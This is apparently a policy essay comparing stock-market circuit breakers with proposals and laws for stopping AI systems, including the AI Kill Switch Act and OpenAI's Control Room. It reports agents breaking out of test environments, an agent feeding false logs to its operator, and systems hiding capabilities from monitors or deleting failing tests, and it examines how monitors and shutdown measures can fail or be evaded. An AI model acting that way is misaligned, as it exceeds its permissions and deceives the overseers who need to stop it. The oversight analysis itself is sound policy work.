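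The single-stock rule, meanwhile, triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

Such a fund normally costs about as much as the shares it holds, because professional traders profit from any difference. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the underlying shares, which pushes the two prices back together. This works only if they can trade both. When some of the shares have not started trading, or trading in the fund may pause at any moment, a trader risks buying one without being able to sell the other. Many will then hold back or demand a much better price, which lets the fund's price fall further and hit its limit again.

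The late openings cannot explain everything. The price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products did not pause. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. The third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times the average. Since the three funds hold much the same shares, the trouble must have come largely from the trading of that one fund. The pauses may have made it worse, but they cannot have started it, because a pause begins only after a price reaches its limit.

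The clearest fault was in how trading restarted. The NYSE's electronic exchange, Arca, allowed a fund's reopening price to differ only slightly from its last price before the pause, so a fund that had fallen much too far reopened much too low. The SEC found that these narrow limits slowed the recovery and may have caused further pauses, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. One fund paused 11 times. The fund industry's association, ICI, added that the exchanges had no common procedure for reopening, which may have made prices more volatile.

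### A restart that depends on conditions

The exchanges and the index publisher corrected these faults. S&P Dow Jones Indices began to use prices from all exchanges, so that a late opening on one of them would no longer freeze part of the index. The SEC (2016) approved a change to the first price band of the day for shares that open without a trade. The band now starts from the previous close instead of the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes, which can be far apart at the open.

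The main reform, in 2017, keeps a share paused until its listing exchange has reopened it, even if that takes more than ten minutes (SEC, 2017). If the reopening auction cannot match buyers and sellers within set price limits, the exchange extends the pause and widens the limits before trying again (NYSE, *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*). On Arca, traders cannot later challenge the auction price as an obvious error. The SEC accepted this because the process that sets the price is measured and transparent.

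In March 2020, funds on exchanges that extended their auctions in this way were less likely to pause again soon after reopening than funds on Nasdaq, which had not yet adopted the method for market-wide halts. The two groups contained different funds, so the extended auctions may not explain the whole difference.

The fund that paused 11 times resembles the AI company whose hour-long pause keeps renewing itself, because in both cases nothing has to improve before the restart. An AI monitor could follow the example of the newer auctions by letting agents restart with few permissions and adding more as long as no new alarm follows. Orders that accumulate during a trading halt show what people are now willing to pay, but a stopped AI system produces no new evidence about whether it is safe, so somebody has to investigate it before the restart.

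### Why traders accept being stopped

A circuit breaker can cost a trader a lot of money, yet brokers rarely treat a halt as an injustice. One reason is that anyone can calculate the day's thresholds from the previous close and watch the index approach them. Another is that hardly anybody exercises judgment during the halt, so there is no official to lobby or accuse of favouritism. The judgment came earlier, when the exchanges filed the rule and the SEC approved it.

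The halt also treats everyone alike. A broker who cannot sell for 15 minutes does not fall behind rivals, because they cannot sell either. If an AI monitor stopped only one company out of ten, the other nine could keep working and take its customers. Stopping all ten would prevent this, but it would also penalize nine companies that had done nothing wrong.

A market-wide halt is usually short and has a known end. When trading stopped at 12:56:17 p.m. on March 18, 2020, the notice to NYSE customers gave the reopening time as 1:11:17. The exchanges also test halts and restarts four times a year. While preparing a 2019 test of what happens the day after a 20% fall, they found that their reopening plans differed, and they agreed on a common one before any such fall occurred.

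### How an AI system differs from a share price

Arithmetic shows whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, at least when its prices are up to date. An AI monitor mostly has to infer danger from indirect signs, such as agents collecting passwords. A price fall is also only a sign of the real danger, a shortage of buyers, and in October 1997 prices fell to the threshold without such a shortage. Even then, nobody could dispute that the threshold had been reached, whereas a company stopped by an AI monitor could dispute both what the monitor had seen and what it meant. The circuit breaker is a better template for simple triggers, such as a model in training reaching the internet, than for a monitor's overall judgment that an agent looks dangerous.

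A market-wide halt also stops the fall in prices that triggers it, since an exchange's prices cannot fall while nobody trades. This works only when the rule applies, and the trading firm Optiver notes in *5 things you should know about* that market-wide breakers do not apply outside regular hours. Major American exchanges scheduled their first overnight sessions for December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The NYSE planned price limits of 20% for its night session, EconoTimes reported in *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026).

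When trading moves to new hours or venues, regulators can usually see it and extend the rule to cover it. AI work is harder to follow, because if a monitor stops a model at one company, the user may give the same task to another company's model or run a freely available one on private machines. The halt would still protect against a fault specific to the stopped system, but not against a person determined to misuse whatever system is available.

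The exchanges have also had decades to adjust their thresholds, with thousands of single-stock pauses a year to learn from. Their mistakes cost investors money, but the market opened again the next morning. An AI monitor could learn from its false stops in the same way, but it could not safely learn from missed stops if even one might cause irreversible harm.

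## Plans that let officials order an AI system stopped

The main American proposals for stopping AI systems would let officials order a shutdown, but they rely mostly on the AI companies to report that something has gone wrong. The tsunami centre in Honolulu, by contrast, can detect danger but cannot order an evacuation.

On July 23, 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. The bill would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. By early October, according to Perez, Congress had not enacted any law for stopping AI systems. Lieu's published draft, dated July 13, is detailed enough to show how such a power might work.

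### What would trigger an order

The bill applies to companies that run a very large AI system, offer it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. It might cover a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model, but might not cover a developer that only publishes a model for download. Such a developer could not shut down other people's copies anyway. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

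Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Officials could order them to do so after any of four kinds of incident:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
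- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The loss-of-control category is by far the broadest. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they do not limit the definition. Read literally, the definition also covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work.

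Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred". Only the incident category for deaths and damage requires harm, so a model that hides something from its monitor has already caused an incident. But officials could not act on a forecast alone, so the bill would not let them stop a well-behaved model merely because they feared it might help someone build a weapon. It is less clear whether they could stop a model that obeys a malicious customer, because the customer might count as its operator and did intend the result.

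The bill sets no standard of proof, but it requires the order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so officials might suspend one account and leave everyone else's access alone. Regulators already use such partial remedies. Perez describes the US road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their automatic steering feature. Tesla sent out a software update that added alerts and restrictions without taking any cars off the road.

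Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version. The bill envisages these measures being used when there is evidence of a "credible risk", before any incident has occurred. Officials could give orders themselves only after finding that an incident had occurred.

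Unlike a stock market halt, an order to stop an AI system depends on judgment at the time of the alarm. A company facing a shutdown order could dispute what its model did, whether anyone intended it and whether a smaller measure would have been enough.

### Penalties and appeals

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check that it has, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress on the incident and the order. Information the company submits is exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

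A company that defies an emergency order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations cost up to $2 million a day. The smallest covered company has revenue of about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a $20 million penalty would be almost fifteen times that. But a company whose system brings in more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, might lose less by paying the penalty than by shutting down completely. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, so the fine isn't the only risk of defying an order.

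Another clause might weaken the duty to keep a working off-switch. It excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies from fines for small faults, but it might also cover a switch that failed during an emergency.

A company that objects to an order can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failing to respond counts as a refusal. A company that files at the last moment may therefore have to wait until seven days after the order for an answer from the same official who stopped its system. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the company also has no explanation to challenge.

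The company instead has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill contains no rule on whether the court may suspend the order during its review. It also has no rule on when the system may restart, so a shutdown could continue until officials withdrew the order or a court overturned it.

An earlier case that Perez discusses shows that winning in court may achieve little. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, since the injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling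 companies later went bankrupt. Under the AI bill, too, a company might overturn one shutdown order and promptly receive another.

### Whether the July break-in would count

All four categories exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, a company would have an incident to report whenever its testers persuaded a model to hide something.

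But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the incident that made the bill seem urgent might fall outside it. The lawmakers announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Lieu presented the bill as a response to models that go rogue and escape their guardrails.

Officials could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the bill as a response to hacks by rogue agents, but Lieu's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain why the testing exclusion fits the case so badly. A narrower exclusion could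 exempt only activity that stays inside the test environment.

Even if the break-in counted, officials would have struggled to act on it in time. They would not have known which company to give the order to until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. The bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Officials could demand documents and investigate, but the bill does not create a monitor to tell them where to look.

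The example of the ten companies would have the same gap. If the agents collecting passwords at 3 a.m. were taking part in a security exercise, the exclusion would probably apply. If the agents were pursuing a goal of their own, officials could order a shutdown, but the company might not tell officials for two weeks. An outside monitor could shorten that delay to an hour and still leave the decision to officials.

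### California's plan for companies that refuse

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". He revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI agents, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends requiring companies to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment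 and regulation.

The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The company, which knows its system best, would therefore get the first chance to act. But waiting for a refusal takes time, and a company that promises to fix the problem hasn't clearly refused. Any law based on the plan would need a deadline after which inaction counts as refusal.

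California's plan would also give officials better information than the federal bill would. Current state law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The new plan would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours. Independent auditors would test systems throughout training, development and deployment. These auditors would be closer to an outside monitor than anything in the federal bill, though officials would still give the order to stop a system.

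| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the danger | Mainly the company, which reports within 15 days | The company, which reports within 48 hours, and independent auditors |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what evidence | A finding that an incident has occurred | An emergency that the company refuses to contain |
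| What they can order | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | An immediate shutdown |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, court review within 60 days | For the legislature to settle |
| Restart rule | None | For the legislature to settle |
| Status | Introduced in July 2026 | Recommendations only; legislators can propose bills from December 7, 2026 |

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports the shutdown power and has promised to move quickly with the legislature, but a federal law might prevent it. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to Faegre Drinker, another Senate bill, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would make the National Security Agency's review of AI models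 mandatory.

A proposed ballot measure in California would set a different condition for intervening. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm". The commission could act without waiting for an incident or a refusal, but it would have to predict a catastrophe, and a company could dispute a prediction more easily than a finding about what its model had already done.

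### Stopping powers in existing law

Few existing rules on AI contain anything comparable. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven include a binding requirement to stop a system or make it possible to stop one. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's law on AI.

This share depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. Counting them as one would make the share seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or sets of company commitments, which are mostly voluntary. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

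Of the seven laws, only those of the EU and Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others apply only to the service around the system, for example by suspending that service or ending a customer's right to use the system. The EU requires a stop button, but it belongs to the business that uses the system, and no public authority may press it. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

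Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a person who receives a request to activate an emergency shutdown must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. However, the minister can only recommend that services adopt such a shutdown.

These laws leave restarts unsettled, and Perez found that none of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would solve part of this problem by requiring companies to keep the weights and activity records, which investigators need. American officials currently have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls they used in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models.

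### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often anyone had stopped an AI system that was causing harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 to develop a classification scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Excluding cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents.

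In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came about in several ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop inside the system | 32 |

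Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, someone had the means and the authority to stop the system but did not use them. In 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal power to require its use. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

Most of the 506 cases differ greatly from those that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover, which weakens the support they seem to offer for giving officials new powers. They include deepfakes, economic harms and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using COMPAS for years despite documented errors and racial bias. A law limited to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power would not have covered it.

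Perez counted 35 agents and other autonomous systems that kept running because either the legal power or the technology to stop them was missing. In 30 cases it was the technology. This supports the bill's requirement that companies build and maintain a way to stop their systems, since an order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. But most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like those that attacked Hugging Face.

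The 80% figure needs similar care because the database collects reported failures, so it probably misses many cases in which somebody quietly stopped a system in time. The meaning of "stop" is also debatable. The study counts it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, but not when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child.

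Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been possible. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five. He made it a rule to classify deepfakes and other generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he recognised that screening such content reliably is not technically feasible. Someone who classified those cases as technical would find a smaller legal gap.

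### Testing the triggers on real incidents

A power to stop AI systems also needs a definition of danger that covers the right cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The criteria address only the question of when governments should coordinate, which requires less certainty than a forced shutdown.

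An assessor applies the criteria in order. The first two filter out incidents that AI did not help cause and those that existing rules exclude, such as some military uses. The third triggers immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred yet, when a model has assisted with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen its weights, or its developer has lost control of it. The fourth groups incidents with a common cause, and the fifth rates the type and severity of the harm. The last three cover harm that spreads across borders, permanent damage with effects in other countries, and near misses.

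The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, including a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Two qualified for an alert, and the assessors discarded three. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harms that build up gradually.

Users of the Grok chatbot, for example, generated up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Each image might rank as only a moderate harm, but the criterion that groups related incidents let the assessors consider the severe harm of millions of images together. The framework normally requires a severity of 4 out of 5, and even together the images reached only 3 in any single category of harm. The assessors escalated the case anyway, which suggests that they relied on judgment beyond the written scale.

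Gomez and colleagues found similar weaknesses in existing laws. California's current law mostly requires companies to report an incident only if it caused actual harm, even when model weights were stolen. Some of its thresholds are very high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a reportable incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, which a company's engineers would find hard to measure. Unlike EU rules for banks and other financial firms, neither law adds up small harms with a common cause.

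The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the first problem because three of its four categories require no harm, but it shares some of the other problems. Officials might struggle to prove that a model had concealed an "intention". The bill also leaves unclear whether ten deaths in ten separate conversations with the same chatbot would count as one incident.

Some harms have no definite beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger set off by any such harm would be on permanently, while one that required a single severe event might never go off. Gomez and colleagues propose acting on an unusual increase instead, as banks do with losses from fraud. That requires a reliable record of the normal level, which only the AI companies have the data to produce.

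Ten incidents are too few to show how often any of these problems would arise, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Better criteria also cannot help when officials don't know whom to send an order to. In one of the ten incidents, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The case met the researchers' criteria for an alert, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

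## Designs in which software sets off the stop

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official would have to consult two others and make a formal finding before giving an order. This process takes far longer than an AI agent needs to do damage, so some researchers have proposed stops that need no human decision when an alarm goes off.

### Speed limits for a market of AI agents

The proposal closest to a stock market's circuit breaker comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI able to do any task people routinely do might first emerge from a network of narrower agents that hire one another for parts of a job. A safety test of any one agent would then miss what the group can do. They propose confining such agents to a controlled market, separate from the open internet, and checking everything that goes in or out.

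Software would monitor the market for signs of a runaway process, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources, or agents creating new tools faster. The mildest response would raise the price of transactions or limit how many requests a fast-moving agent can send. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it, whereas a halt on the stock exchange expires after 15 minutes.

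These triggers mostly measure pace, which is only loosely related to danger. A burst of transactions might come from a dangerous chain reaction or from a busy afternoon. An intruder who worked at an ordinary speed would not set them off, and in the example of the ten companies, an hour of collecting passwords might not either. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and would keep the exact trigger conditions secret from the market's participants, whereas any stockbroker can calculate the day's thresholds before trading opens.

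Authorised overseers could stop individual agents in the market, and some automated systems might need the same power because people react too slowly. Several independent bodies could also investigate and intervene. Nothing in the design lets an agent's owner refuse a halt, so an outside monitor would have binding power over everyone who joined the market. Stopping one agent is not enough if it has already passed work to others, so the overseers would have to track every delegated task. Each agent would also carry an unforgeable digital identifier tied to a verified legal owner.

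The market does not exist, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed. Their design also depends on agents staying inside the market. Companies already let agents use the open internet because much of the useful work is there, and each connection to the outside would make the market more valuable but less secure.

### Automatic stops for accidents, human decisions for attacks

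*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes using automatic breakers for only some emergencies. It covers catastrophic incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and it distinguishes accidents from attacks.

An automatic breaker suits accidents, in which no AI system is trying to defeat its overseers. For example, many agents might compete for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another ends the process, and the breaker can reset quickly. In an attack, the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it, and a quick reset would let it try again. People should then authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

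Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network, and class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage, although the paper's summary lists simultaneous shutdowns in several countries as a class 2 breaker.

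If a breaker failed or somebody tampered with it, the default would be disconnection, as in OpenAI's Control Room. After any stop, systems would restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The paper does not say who could override an automatic breaker while it was in force.

A larger gap is that Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to later work, though the right response depends on knowing whether an incident is an accident or an attack. Gruetzemacher draws on stock market halts, power grids that disconnect when the frequency strays and nuclear reactors that shut down when a reading exceeds a safe limit. These all respond to a number, whatever caused it to change. An AI breaker could also stop a system before anyone knows the cause, with a quick restart only if investigators concluded that the incident was an accident. People would then judge the cause before the restart, when they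 have more time.

Gruetzemacher argues that automatic breakers could be introduced now with little political opposition because other industries already use them. That is plausible for a breaker inside a company's own data centre, but a national breaker that stopped other people's systems would first need a law.

### A weekly power cut unless somebody prevents it

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, the writer Ben Rosenfeld (2026) suggests a system with no monitor. Mechanical breakers, with no connection to the internet, would be fitted to the power supply of every large data centre, internet provider and major traffic hub. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would cut the power unless someone at its site had prevented it in the preceding three hours. An international body would set the standards, and each country would enforce them. Rosenfeld has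 not built the system and asks readers to help develop it.

The idea resembles the pedal a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. An AI system could not disable such a breaker over the internet. Rosenfeld hopes that a system that knew about the breakers would hesitate to harm the people who keep its power on.

But the breaker detects only whether somebody has acted. It would do nothing about a danger that the people on site had not noticed, and an agent that escaped just after the weekly deadline could run for almost seven days. The site's operator also holds the override, so a company that wanted to carry on could do so unless a law required it to let the breaker trip in specified circumstances.

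False stops would be common. Even if forgetfulness cut power to each of 10,000 sites only once in 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, an average of one site a week would still lose power. Some of those sites would carry telephone calls.

Licensed chips would allow a more selective stop. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. An outside body could then stop one company by declining to renew its licence, and the company could not simply refuse. How quickly the stop took effect would depend on the length of the licence, since a chip with a week left could run for another week. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attacks, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every chip.

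### A 35-second stop that belongs to OpenAI

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), OpenAI uses a system called Control Room to halt its own models within 35 seconds. The system covers all of the company's research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

OpenAI had reason to want a faster stop after an agent reached the internet from a training environment in September 2026 and ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) also mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

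The 35 seconds start once a person or a monitoring model has decided to intervene, whereas the two and a half hours, more than 250 times as long, also include the time it took to reach that decision. If staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows them to identify a false alarm, the speed of the switch makes little difference.

No law entitles an outside monitor to use Control Room. OpenAI's published safety policy does commit it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires companies to adopt some policy of this kind (Fortune, 2026).

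Commercial switches have the same limit. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials agents need. The customer decides when to use it.

| Design | What sets off the stop | What it cuts | Who can override it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Unusual pace or use of resources | Anything from one agent's requests to all non-essential activity | Authorised overseers, though the details are open | Proposal |
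| Gruetzemacher | Fast failures in closely linked systems, with no thresholds given | Anything from one system to national networks | Not specified | Proposal |
| Rosenfeld | Nobody on site acts before the weekly deadline | Power to data centres and internet hubs | The operator of each site | Proposal |
| OpenAI | A decision by staff or monitoring models | Model output for a research job | OpenAI | In use |

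### Whether the signal reaches the danger

A stop signal has to go to someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes several levels at which an AI system can be stopped, from the chips and buildings that run it to the software and networks through which it acts. The "intervention owner" at each level has technical control of the switch and may not be the company that developed the system.

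Each owner can make a narrow or a broad cut. A network operator might block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre might disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader cuts do more damage to bystanders but may be necessary when nobody knows exactly where the dangerous system is running.

If a customer misuses a commercial model, the developer can often deal with it by blocking that customer. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its company's knowledge might require several switches held by different organisations. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that before ordering a stop, an official may need to know where the incident started, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls the relevant switch and how to reach them. Somebody must also check afterwards that the stop worked.

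An automatic trigger needs most of these answers in advance. The ten companies in the example could each register a switch for their own models, and the monitor could then select the right one. But it would have no switch for an agent run by an eleventh company.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It places this last in a series of increasingly drastic steps.

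| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
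| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | One missed connection may be enough to keep the system online, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

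Control Room acts on the model itself, so it can make a precise cut, whereas Rosenfeld's breakers cut the power supply, which also stops the systems of every other customer in the building.

The study illustrates the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs. A monitor that relied on those logs would miss the break-ins. Even if it detected them, a signal to the model's original developer would not stop the agent, because the developer has no control over the firm's copy.

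Finding the hardware might also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could run at sites that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the data centres where it was trained. A law that required breakers only in the largest data centres would miss many of these sites.

Cutting the grid connection would not necessarily stop a data centre, even after somebody had found it. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The US government relied on this ability during a heatwave in July 2026, when the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that households had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

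Some data centres don't depend on the grid. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites an industry tracker showing that about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already supplies data centres in the United States, and that companies have announced or planned another 90 gigawatts. So a breaker would have to sit between the computers and all of their power sources, including generators and batteries.

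The law causes further delay. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped system quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. By the time they obtained and enforced an order, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026).

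These conclusions apply to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. A power cut would probably fail, even with perfect laws, against an agent that could move to new machines faster than anyone could find it. The study also leaves out controls on the model itself, so its findings don't count against connecting an outside monitor to something like Control Room. They do suggest that cutting the power is a poor substitute if a company refuses to make that connection.

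### What could have stopped the July break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an outside monitor would have seen very different things depending on which company it was watching.

A monitor at Hugging Face could have recognised an attack, but it would have had no source to stop. It could have blocked the intruders' access to Hugging Face's machines, which Hugging Face did by itself.

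At OpenAI, the monitor would have had to recognise a real attack in the middle of a hacking test. The test was meant to produce hostile behaviour, so an alarm for any hacking would have gone off constantly. The sign of a real attack was that the agents had gone beyond the machines they had permission to attack. To detect this, the monitor would have needed records of the agents' connections and an up-to-date list of the permitted machines.

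With such a list, a simple trigger might have been enough, because any connection to an unlisted machine could have stopped the test. The list would also prevent the company whose agents are collecting passwords at 3 a.m. from cancelling the stop merely by saying it had ordered a security exercise, because its permission would cover only the listed machines. Somebody would have to check the list, though, since a company could avoid stops by listing too many machines.

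The right thing to stop was OpenAI's model, because the agents could not have planned further steps without new output from it. Any programs they had already started elsewhere might have kept running. Cutting the power would also have stopped unrelated work, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whose power to cut.

There may have been plenty of time to stop the system, if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day ahead. Suppose an outside monitor with the same access had checked only once an hour, and OpenAI's staff had then used their full 30 minutes to check whether the alarm was false. The stop would have come about an hour and a half after the first sign, with more than 22 hours to spare.

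On that estimate, a warning would have been enough if staff had acted on it, and the monitor would not have needed the power to stop the agents itself. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. Axios does not report how many harmless tests the same monitoring would have flagged. If staff had already dismissed many false alarms, they might have dismissed this warning too.

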